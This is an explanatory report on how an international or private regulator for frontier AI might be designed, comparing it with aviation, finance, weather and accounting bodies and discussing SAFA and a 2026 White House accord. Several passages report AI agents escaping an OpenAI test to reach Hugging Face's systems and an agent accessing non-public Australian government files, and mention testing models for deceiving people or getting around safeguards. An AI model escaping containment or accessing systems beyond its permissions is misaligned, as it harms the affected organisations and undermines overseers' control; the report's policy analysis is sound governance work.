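# Designing an international regulator for frontier AI development

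## What would an international regulator of frontier AI do?

An international regulator of frontier AI, backed by several states, would set rules for the companies developing the most capable AI systems and check whether they comply. No such regulator exists yet, but other fields have rough counterparts. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for air travel, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts their material to weapons.

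Scholars have proposed an equivalent for AI since at least 2018. The question became urgent for governments in 2026. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) broke out of a test at OpenAI and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health-statistics portal. A later Australian review found that the agent had reached no sensitive personal data, according to a November 2026 article in the trade publication Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

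### Frontier AI and the bodies that might govern it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them, so the models it covers are meant to change. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from Chinese technology companies and from universities in several countries, defines the frontier by what systems can do and sets no fixed threshold for their size or the computing power used to train them. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that a model that counted as frontier a year ago is now outdated and widely available. A regulator's founding text therefore cannot simply list the models it covers, and someone has to keep updating which models count.

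An industry body is an organisation that companies set up, fund, and can freely join or leave. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one to set standards, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). A self-regulatory organisation is also private, but it makes and enforces rules for its own industry, usually under the supervision of a public agency. States create an intergovernmental organisation by agreement and are its members.

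Most formal intergovernmental organisations have the same four parts. A founding treaty sets out the organisation's purpose, powers and conditions of membership. An assembly of all members meets at intervals, and a smaller governing council makes decisions between those meetings. A permanent staff, the secretariat, does the daily work under a director. At the IAEA, the assembly is the annual General Conference and the council is the Board of Governors, which oversees operations year-round. Some groups of states lack most of these parts. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos from the Institute for Law & AI, classifies the G7 and the G20 as informal intergovernmental organisations, which are loose coalitions with no founding charter.

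These bodies issue standards, recommendations and binding rules, which differ in force. A standard is an agreed specification, for example of how to run a test or what an aircraft must carry. A recommendation advises members on what they should do. Neither obliges anyone by itself, whereas a state or company that breaks a binding rule breaks a treaty or a law. The Codex Alimentarius, a collection of food standards, is internationally recognized but has no means of enforcement. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The text rules out using AI for mass surveillance, and China and Russia signed it, but it has no enforcement mechanism, as Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes.

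A standard gains force when others attach consequences to it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, is only an informal arrangement, yet banks cut their dealings with countries on its blacklist. Biometric Update makes the same point about AI agents: a standard can specify how an agent proves its identity and what records it must leave, but governments have to decide who must comply, who inspects and what happens after a failure.

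### Seven functions, of which two are regulation

Maas and Villalobos sort 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models, each with its own function. Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, describe four institutions. The two lists overlap a good deal.

| Function | Existing example | Closest of the four institutions from 2023 | Regulation? |
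|---|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Commission on Frontier AI | No |
| Building political agreement and norms | G20 | Advanced AI Governance Organization, in part | No |
| Coordinating policy and regulation | ICAO, FATF | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Yes, where someone checks compliance |
| Enforcing standards or restrictions | IAEA inspections | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors | Yes |
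| Keeping stability and responding to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | None | No |
| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | AI Safety Project | No |
| Sharing benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine partnership | Frontier AI Collaborative | No |

Regulation, in the ordinary sense, needs a rule and some way to tell whether anyone keeps it. Enforcing standards meets both requirements, and coordinating policy can. Of the four institutions Ho and colleagues describe, only the Advanced AI Governance Organization comes close. It would set standards, help states implement them, and "possibly" monitor compliance. LawAI lists it under both policy coordination and standards enforcement, and uses "integrated regulator" for a body that combines coordination with monitoring and verification, meaning checks by inspection, measurement or records that a party does what it has agreed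 to do.

An international regulator could monitor compliance more or less intrusively. The mildest option Ho and colleagues describe is self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. ICAO and FATF go further and examine whether each state has adopted adequate rules and, in some cases, whether it applies them. Under the most intrusive option, inspectors would detect and visit large data centres, roughly as the IAEA visits nuclear plants. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals rely on mechanisms, such as metering built into chips, that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance.

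International regulators impose penalties less often than their name suggests. ICAO audits states, not airlines. Its members can suspend the vote of a state that fails to comply, and they are all expected to bar an airline that breaks the rules from their airspace, so the more serious penalty comes from the states themselves. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), ICAO's counterpart for shipping, has had compulsory audits since 2016 but has almost no power to act on the findings. Ho and colleagues imagine something close to the aviation arrangement, in which states would refuse imports of AI from countries without the organisation's certificate. Other proposals in the LawAI review go much further. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Ho's co-authors, wanted a global body that could order changes to a generative AI model or halt its use, and the campaign group PauseAI wanted an agency that would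 have to approve any training run above a certain size before it began.

Functions other than regulation also affect whether an international regulator could work. Scientific consensus helps a regulator decide what to regulate, and the UN already has an expert panel on AI to build that consensus. The difficulty is producing assessments quickly enough, since the IPCC takes six to seven years over each of its climate assessments. A state might accept strict rules in return for access to AI systems that it could not build, though a body that distributes powerful general-purpose models may also spread their dangerous uses. A joint research project could improve the safety methods on which standards depend, but it could also draw safety researchers away from the companies building the systems.

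Ho and colleagues did not propose a body to handle emergencies, which looks like a gap after the incidents of 2026. Precedents include the World Health Organization's power to declare an international health emergency and a 1986 convention that provides for early notice of nuclear accidents. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests a common classification of AI risks, citing the IAEA's scale for rating nuclear events. National preparation is limited. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, using public information up to August 2026, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

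### Why act internationally at all?

The case for an international regulator rests on three claims of unequal strength: harm crosses borders, developers can move away from strict rules, and each state fears falling behind if it alone is strict.

The claim about harm is the strongest. People can use AI products from abroad, and an attack or accident that begins in one country can do damage in another, so a state may fail to protect its residents however strict its own rules are. The Australian case is a close example. The developer, OpenAI, was American, and the files were on an Australian government portal. OpenAI was still testing the agent, so a rule about products on sale in Australia would have applied too late.

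But this does not apply to all of AI. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on global AI governance, argues that existing human-rights norms and product-liability law can deal with bias and ordinary safety, and that what is really missing globally is red lines around systems that people could not control or contain. The evidence on those systems is thinner. The World Internet Conference judges that misuse, false information and failures in critical systems already cause considerable harm, but that the conditions that might trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood. The case for international rules therefore covers a fairly narrow class of systems, and rests partly on harms already seen and partly on precaution.

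Chesterman and the Carnegie Endowment both expect companies to drift towards permissive jurisdictions, which is known as regulatory arbitrage. Chesterman's example of a country that lost ground by acting too soon comes from another field, stem-cell research in the United States after a 2001 moratorium. Frontier AI development is probably harder to move than stem-cell research, because it needs enormous amounts of specialised computing, and a few countries hold the cloud industry and chip supply chain behind it. A jurisdiction with a large market can also reach foreign developers by regulating what they sell there, as the European Union does, although Carnegie doubts that any one jurisdiction's approach will become the world's benchmark.

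Governments can also stop a company from providing its models. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. This is hard to reconcile with the view that developers are moving beyond governments' control. But it supports international action for a different reason, because users in every other country lost access through a decision their own governments had no part in.

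States' fear of losing ground in AI has had mixed effects on regulation. China wrote strict, binding rules for generative AI, then relaxed some of them for fear of holding back its industry. France, Germany and Italy had misgivings about strict treatment of the most general models in the EU's AI Act, but the EU passed the act anyway. These cases suggest that competition softens national rules more than it prevents them. The same fear makes an international agreement worth having, but it also gives states a reason to hesitate before signing one, since a state that complies may lose out to one that cheats in secret. The states with the leading developers have the most to lose, and neither the United States nor China signed the call for an international institution that 22 leaders made in September 2026.

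If all three claims hold, states need to coordinate, but not necessarily through a new organisation. LawAI describes the alternatives. States could rely on the reach of their domestic laws, apply existing international law to AI, extend the mandates of existing organisations, or sign a treaty that creates no organisation. Maas and Villalobos concede that states have recently tended to extend what already exists.

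### One body or several

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, made a positive case for that tendency. It expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them, like the one that already deals with climate change. Carnegie argues that AI governance has to advance on several fronts at once, so it helps to divide the work among institutions. Their membership can vary, since some problems need every state, others need only a few that share aims or have the relevant technology, and others need companies to take part. Several loose arrangements can also begin work on voluntary commitments without waiting years for a treaty that legislatures may never ratify. Carnegie admits that institutions without central coordination leave gaps and duplicate one another's work, and that a dissatisfied state can go forum shopping, choosing whichever body suits it, or set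 up a rival.

Past cases suggest that those drawbacks deserve more weight than Carnegie gives them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised*, compared trade, which has one dominant organisation, with the environment, which has hundreds of agreements. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, and an amendment resolved the conflict with climate policy only decades later. Forum shopping has mostly favoured powerful states. For example, developed countries moved the dispute over intellectual property in trade from one UN body to another and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), despite protests from developing countries. Having many institutions also doesn't guarantee the division of labour that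 Carnegie hopes for. A 2025 analysis, summarised in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions and found them only weakly differentiated by function.

Carnegie was also answering a broader question. One body for every use of AI, from hospitals to weapons, does look hopeless. One body for the development of frontier models would have a narrower job, and many other institutions could handle research, access and the uses of AI in particular industries. Cihon and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that a central body might take on a limited set of connected issues. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from theory, that a model of overlapping institutions fits commercial AI reasonably well but fits the most advanced systems badly, because rival states treat those systems as strategic assets.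 If that is right, though, the rivalry is a problem for a single regulator too.

The reply has other limits, which Cihon and colleagues acknowledge. Central bodies are slow to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. A single body also gives lobbyists a single target, which can make regulatory capture easier, where the regulator serves the companies it regulates instead of the public. A scattered system has a similar problem, though, because powerful companies are best able to send people to every meeting. A bad design can block better ones for years, which Cihon and colleagues consider worse than fragmentation. They also expect that a central body would probably have to restrict its membership to keep its rules strict, or weaken its rules to attract everyone.

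Another option is to wait for scattered institutions to merge gradually. A general tariff agreement and many regional and sectoral treaties eventually merged into the WTO, after decades of forum shopping and inaction.

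## What have AI companies built themselves, and where does it fall short?

AI companies began setting up joint bodies in 2016, ten years before the 22 leaders called for an international institution. An international regulator might grow out of one of these bodies. So far they have published guidance, paid for research and shared information, but none has had the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

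### The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to study the effects of AI and agree on good practice. Apple joined a few months later. The founders gave companies and non-profit organisations equal numbers of board seats. Membership grew to around a hundred organisations, including universities, campaign groups and media companies, while the large technology companies supplied much of the money. The Partnership launched a public database of AI incidents and has published guidance on AI-generated media and on releasing large models, but members are free to ignore the guidance and nobody inspects them.

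Two members left the Partnership on AI in 2020 for different reasons. The search company Baidu, which had joined in 2018 as the first Chinese member, did not renew its membership. Press reports attributed this to the cost, though relations between China and the United States were also getting worse. Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned that October. It wrote that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitude or lead them to consult civil society systematically, and that civil society's role in the organisation was shrinking. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition used for mass surveillance, which the Partnership was unlikely to support because its members included companies working on the technology.

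Access Now complained even though civil society had equal seats on the Partnership's board. Those seats gave civil society little influence over the companies because the board made no decisions that were binding on them.

The Frontier Model Forum is narrower, and only companies that develop frontier models can join. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in July 2023. Later that year, they appointed its first director and launched a $10 million fund for independent safety research, as McKay reports in *Frontier Model Forum Announces New Executive Director*. The fund was mainly for new ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This is useful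 work that competitors would probably not have done separately. But the Forum cannot punish its members, and they can leave if membership becomes inconvenient.

### How FINRA regulates US brokers

The companies looked to US finance for their next body. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit corporation that polices stockbroking firms. It took its present form in 2007, but its legal basis is a 1938 law that let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets.

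With narrow exceptions, the law requires a firm that trades securities for the US public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is in practice the only one it can join. A firm that dislikes FINRA's rules therefore can't resign and keep trading. More than 3,000 firms are members.

FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC must approve most of them, after public comment, before they take effect. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can amend its rules. FINRA's examiners visit firms and demand records, and refusing to hand them over is itself an offence. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and expulsion ends the firm's business with the public. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA is funded mostly by the firms, but its by-laws require more public governors than industry governors on the board.

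US law may not allow a private regulator to use such powers without a government supervisor. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought expelling a firm without this review would probably give government power to a private body unlawfully. A private AI regulator that sought FINRA's powers would likely face the same objection.

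Even so, FINRA has a reputation for leniency. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects the complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokers who fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, while SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has an interest in finding misconduct. None of these complaints shows that a government agency would have been stricter, but they do suggest that compulsory membership and a public majority are not enough to keep an industry-funded regulator tough.

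### Hassabis's proposal and Amodei's alternative

Demis Hassabis proposed an AI counterpart to FINRA in July 2026, when he ran Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he asked the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry so that it could afford good engineers and enough computing power for large-scale tests. He gave up running Google's AI work in August, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

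The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier. Its developer would share it up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous abilities in areas like cyber security and biology, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. The body would revise the tests often, perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the tests at first, but later the body would build its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

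All of this would start as voluntary. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and openly published ones, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the US market. Models below the thresholds would be exempt. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

The essay is vague about who would be in charge. It asks for a board that "includes" independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, but they could be a small minority, such as two members out of twenty. Hassabis went further in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He described a board with an independent majority and said he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

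Critics concentrated on the move from voluntary to compulsory testing. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Kahn's readers, in effect, that he understood the pragmatism but wanted a precise route to mandatory rules and independent audits. The essay sets no date for making tests compulsory and leaves open who would decide whether they work. In a response that thezvi reproduces in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the plan didn't specify what would happen once testers found a model dangerous. His complaint fits the voluntary stage, which could last for years, but is a little unfair to the later stage, when a failed test would keep a model off the US market.

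Under the proposal, models would also be checked too late to prevent some of the harms already seen. A review before release does little about agents that escape during testing, as OpenAI's did in the month Hassabis published his essay. Hassabis would encourage developers to keep strong internal security, but he proposes nothing further on that point.

He gave only a short plan for the rest of the world, in which the US body would be a starting point for shared international standards and, he hoped, lead other countries towards a consensus. Kahn thinks the body could gain influence abroad without a treaty, because foreign developers who want American customers would have to pass, and other governments might rely on its findings as many do on US drug approvals. But he also recognizes that a government building a powerful model for its own military doesn't need the US market, so the body would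 never see that model. A country that relied on American findings would also have no say in how the body reached them.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, preferred a government agency with the power to block unsafe models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Axios judged that he and Hassabis mainly disagreed about who should hold the authority, which is a considerable disagreement. An agency has legal powers from the day it opens, and no company can withdraw from it. But it needs an act of Congress and must recruit engineers on government salaries, and a president can interfere with its leadership.

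The last two problems have already occurred at the US government's small testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kahn reports that its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. A private body would probably find it easier to hire and keep staff. Whether it would be more independent depends on how much the companies paying for it can interfere.

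Both men were reacting to a government that was already intervening without settled rules. After the June directive, Anthropic had to negotiate the release of its models with no procedure to follow. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. By then, testing in the United States was only formally voluntary, and a company could reasonably want a regulator just to know what was expected of it.

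### How SAFA lost its government supervisor

Hassabis's idea quickly found support. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who usually opposed regulation, preferred it to direct government control. According to Kahn, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering such a body under the SEC and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan.

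By September the federal plan had stalled. A draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account, puts more weight on public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since objections from two of the country's largest technology companies would make an order harder to support. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on industry standards before the government went any further.

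OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) revealed the body's provisional name, SAFA. Citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, it reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

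SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. An unreliable news aggregator carried reports of a formal launch, but no major outlet seems to have confirmed them, and the latest firm information is still the plans from late September.

Under those plans, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, work out how companies should carry out promises they have already made, and accredit auditors. The plan to write reporting rules shows that three years after the Frontier Model Forum was founded, its leading members still had none in common. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would help, and remarked that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution.

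Much was still undecided. Some members of the working group wanted SAFA to run its own tests because they thought CAISI lacked the resources, but they had not agreed how the two would divide the work. The group was discussing well-known candidates for the top posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. It also had not settled the terms of membership. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and many developers of open models, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that SAFA could become a new barrier to entry, and that some competitors, especially developers of open models, would find it hard to take part in setting standards.

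The table compares FINRA with the two plans for AI.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law for nearly all brokers | Voluntary at first, with passing the tests later a condition of the US market | Voluntary, with terms undecided |
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight, with no agency named | None |
| Approval of rules | SEC approves most rules | Not specified | No outside approval planned |
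| Examinations | Its own examiners, with a right to see records | Tests of models before release | Support for outside testers, with its own tests under discussion |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the trade | Exclusion from the US market at the compulsory stage | Not set out |
| Board | More public than industry governors | Independent majority, according to Axios | Not announced |

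The companies kept FINRA as their model but dropped compulsory membership and SEC approval of rules, which give FINRA most of its power. SAFA could still write fines into a contract with its members and expel a member that refused to pay. But a broker expelled from FINRA loses its business, while an AI developer expelled from SAFA would lose very little unless customers, insurers or governments required membership.

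Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, for example, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A law like the brokers' law could require Meta to join even if he disagreed.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after the news about SAFA, President Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

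Each company made four commitments:

1. It will monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in cyber security, biology and chemistry, and make sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. It will give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. It will have an outside auditor or evaluator check the same things.
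4. It will set up an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and to see that the company acts on them.

These commitments improve on Hassabis's proposal by covering training as well as release. The first comes close to describing what went wrong at Hugging Face. But according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, they don't go much beyond what the leading companies had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently said they would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The accord probably matters more for Meta, which signed it despite opposing common standards.

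The government appoints no common auditor and there is no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The reports then go to the company's own board. The internal team depends on employees who can raise problems safely, and there is some doubt that they can. In October three OpenAI researchers said that the company had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), though this is their side of the story. In the same article David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a senior post in OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

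The administration has since added some deadlines. After officials met the companies on 3 December, the White House announced that each would form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Outsiders will soon be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but they may not be able to find out what the auditor concludes.

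The commitments could be made enforceable in several ways. The most direct would be a law or regulation, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into one. Without a new law, federal agencies could write the commitments into their contracts with AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against a company that deceives consumers, and investors in the listed companies could sue over false statements about compliance. A 2025 California law also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and they can face penalties for not following it, so a developer that copied the accord into its framework would be bound by it under that law. In December 2025, however, Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI.

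Most of these routes would punish a company for breaking a commitment but would not strengthen a weak one. The accord is only 308 words long, so a company has plenty of room to argue that it has complied. The minimum standards due in January could therefore matter more than the accord, if they are published and are specific enough for an auditor to find a breach.

The accord may also affect whether the companies can cooperate. Competitors who agree to slow down or hold back products risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei has said the government would need to grant a narrow waiver. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and how fast they improve. One sentence of the accord has the companies meeting regularly to set standards, and the Center for AI Safety suggests that this sentence could be the most important part of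 the accord if it works as the waiver Amodei wanted.

One sentence seems unlikely to achieve that. In 1975 the Supreme Court found that antitrust law did not apply to the fixed commissions charged on stock exchanges, because Congress had put those commissions under the SEC's supervision. SAFA would have no such supervisor, and private plaintiffs can sue even when the government chooses not to. The companies may have made SAFA legally riskier to run by going ahead without federal oversight, particularly if it ever tried to coordinate a slowdown.

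### How good is the case for private governance?

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, argues for private regulators in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that AI changes too quickly for legislatures and ordinary agencies, and that most of the people who understand it work in the private sector. He thinks lawsuits would work no better, because courts would set standards unpredictably and only after someone had been harmed.

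In Ball's scheme, a government body licenses private organisations to write safety standards and audit developers against them. Developers can choose whether to seek certification. A certified developer is protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models, but loses that protection if it stops complying or behaves recklessly. Several private regulators could compete, which might produce better standards but might also let developers look for the most lenient regulator. As a safeguard, Ball would let the government revoke the licence of a regulator that neglects its job.

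Events in 2026 support his view of government. CAISI struggled to keep a director, the executive order failed, and Robinson says that model generations are now weeks apart. Congress is unlikely to keep a list of dangerous capabilities up to date at that speed.

These examples give less support to the idea that private bodies are quick. The companies were quick to share and fund research, but slow to agree on anything that might embarrass or constrain them, such as a common duty to report incidents. They have also been willing to sign statements that commit them to little. Several sent executives to Buckingham Palace on 4 December for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, a set of industry-backed guidelines that The National describes as not designed to shape future regulation.

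Nobody has tried what Ball proposed, so this doesn't refute him. His private regulators would hold a government licence that they could lose, and developers would have a strong financial reason to join. SAFA has neither feature. Hassabis told Axios that companies would value the prestige of being designated a frontier developer. Some might, but prestige has not persuaded Meta, and it is a weak reason to accept a test that could delay a profitable release.

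Ball's incentive covers harm from customers' misuse, whereas the incidents of July and September involved a developer's own agents. The developer would still be liable for those under ordinary law, which is probably right, but the offer of a certificate would give it little extra reason to prevent them.

His scheme is also hard to apply internationally. It works because a legislature can grant or refuse protection in its own courts. An international body has no courts in which developers fear being sued, so it would have to offer them something else, such as access to its member states' markets.

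## How have private bodies in other fields gained state members or public powers?

As planned, SAFA would have no states as members, no government supervisor and no law obliging anyone to join. Several older private bodies started in much the same position. States later joined some of them, and for others made the rules compulsory or came to rely on the body's inspections. The five cases below come from weather forecasting, accounting, sport, internet names and nuclear power. Only the weather organisation became a full intergovernmental organisation.

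### Weather: states replaced an association with a treaty

Heads of national weather services agreed in 1873 to create the International Meteorological Organization. The telegraph had made it possible to follow a storm across Europe, but countries took measurements in different units and at different hours. Although the members worked for governments, the organisation was a private association. *Meteorology as Infrastructural Globalism* (Edwards, 2006) describes a weak organisation whose standards national services could ignore. It had no permanent secretariat until 1926, and the secretariat's budget never exceeded $20,000 a year. One of its projects collected monthly averages from about 500 weather stations around the world. The figures for 1911 came out in 1917, and some later volumes were thirteen years late.

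The directors disagreed about whether to ask governments for help. Some feared they would become spokesmen for their governments and lose a place where they could talk as scientists. Others thought weather services would never follow a common standard unless governments committed them to it. This second view gained ground after 1919, when a treaty on air navigation gave a new commission of governments the job of setting weather rules for aviation, bypassing the association. The change came because the directors were losing control of their standards to a rival backed by governments, not because of a disaster.

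In 1929 the association wrote to governments asking for official status, and most of them ignored the letter. From 1935 it invited governments directly to its meetings and asked them to appoint their weather directors as official representatives, which Edwards calls seeking endorsement "by stealth". A draft treaty was ready in 1939, but the war interrupted the work. The directors finished the text in Washington in October 1947. According to the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) own history, the treaty took effect in March 1950, after thirty states had ratified it, and WMO replaced the association a year later. The process took 22 years, but only five after talks resumed in 1946.

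The treaty left the experts with a good deal of control. WMO's *Convention of the World Meteorological Organization* (2011) gives each member one vote in a congress that meets about every four years, and most decisions need a two-thirds majority. Only heads of weather services can be elected to the Executive Council, where they must act for the organisation rather than their own countries. The staff may not take instructions from any government. The congress sets each member's share of the costs and can suspend a member that doesn't pay.

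The treaty did less to make the standards binding. Members must "do their utmost" to carry out the congress's decisions, but a state that finds a technical requirement impracticable can decline by giving the secretary-general its reasons in writing. The Soviet Union, for example, kept its own observing hours. In 1955 the congress separated "standard" practices, which were needed for a minimum set of global data, from "recommended" ones, and for many years states departed from both.

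Edwards considers technical assistance the most direct of the WMO's powers. By 1972 the WMO and the UN's development programmes had spent about $55 million on weather services in some 100 developing countries, including funding for 1,500 fellowships. Many newly independent states were building their services at the time, so they could learn the common methods from the start. The United States paid for most of the WMO's own share of this work.

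The directors who had feared politics were partly right. American lawyers advised the 1947 conference that only sovereign states recognised by the UN could be full members, a rule that came to exclude the People's Republic of China and divided countries like Germany. The conference also suspended the rights of Spain's weather director because of a UN resolution, according to the 1948 note *World Meteorological Organization*. Excluding countries made little sense for forecasting, since weather crosses the borders of unrecognised states too. The WMO let excluded countries send observers, but Cuba was still denouncing their treatment at the 1971 congress.

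Weather services nevertheless had a strong reason to stay, because no country can forecast well from its own data alone. Edwards told Eos, an earth science magazine, that "everybody has an incentive to participate". AI developers do not need one another's data in this way.

The UN's tourism agency has a similar origin. National tourism offices formed a union in The Hague in 1925. By the 1970s its members were the tourism bodies of 109 states and territories, and it had 88 associate members, some of them private, according to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Projet de loi portant approbation des statuts de l'Organisation mondiale du Tourisme* (1975). In September 1970 the union's assembly adopted statutes for an intergovernmental organisation, which took effect in January 1975. The union's secretary-general stayed on as secretary-general of the new body until its members elected one.

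The statutes, republished by the World Tourism Organization (2007), describe a "transformation" of the union. A legal commentary, *The World Tourism Organisation* (2009), calls the circumstances "decidedly unusual". A private association cannot make itself an organisation of states just by writing a treaty, so 51 states had to accept the statutes before the new body existed.

Both organisations began with full members who were mostly public officials or official agencies rather than companies, so governments didn't have to take control from private owners. An association of AI companies would be asking for a much larger change.

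### Accounting: laws made private standards compulsory

On 29 June 1973, accountancy bodies from nine countries founded the International Accounting Standards Committee in London, according to *Governance and accountability of the IFRS Foundation*. The committee wrote common accounting rules because investors could not easily compare companies that followed different national ones, but it had no power over any company. In 2001 a full-time board took over writing the standards, under a non-profit foundation registered in Delaware. The foundation is now called the IFRS Foundation, after its International Financial Reporting Standards.

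States gave these standards legal force without joining the body that sets them. In 2002 the European Union passed a regulation requiring companies listed on its stock exchanges to use them in their group accounts from 2005, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require them for most listed companies. The EU kept its power to decide by requiring its own endorsement before each new standard applies in Europe, and in 2004 it left out parts of the standard on financial instruments.

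These laws created an accountability problem, because a private board in London was now writing rules that companies had to obey. The financial crisis made the problem worse. In October 2008 European governments wanted banks to have more freedom in how they valued assets whose prices had collapsed, and the European Commission threatened to change the rule for Europe on its own. The board gave way within days and skipped its usual public consultation. It had no public supervisor to defend it and no procedure for governments to press their case openly.

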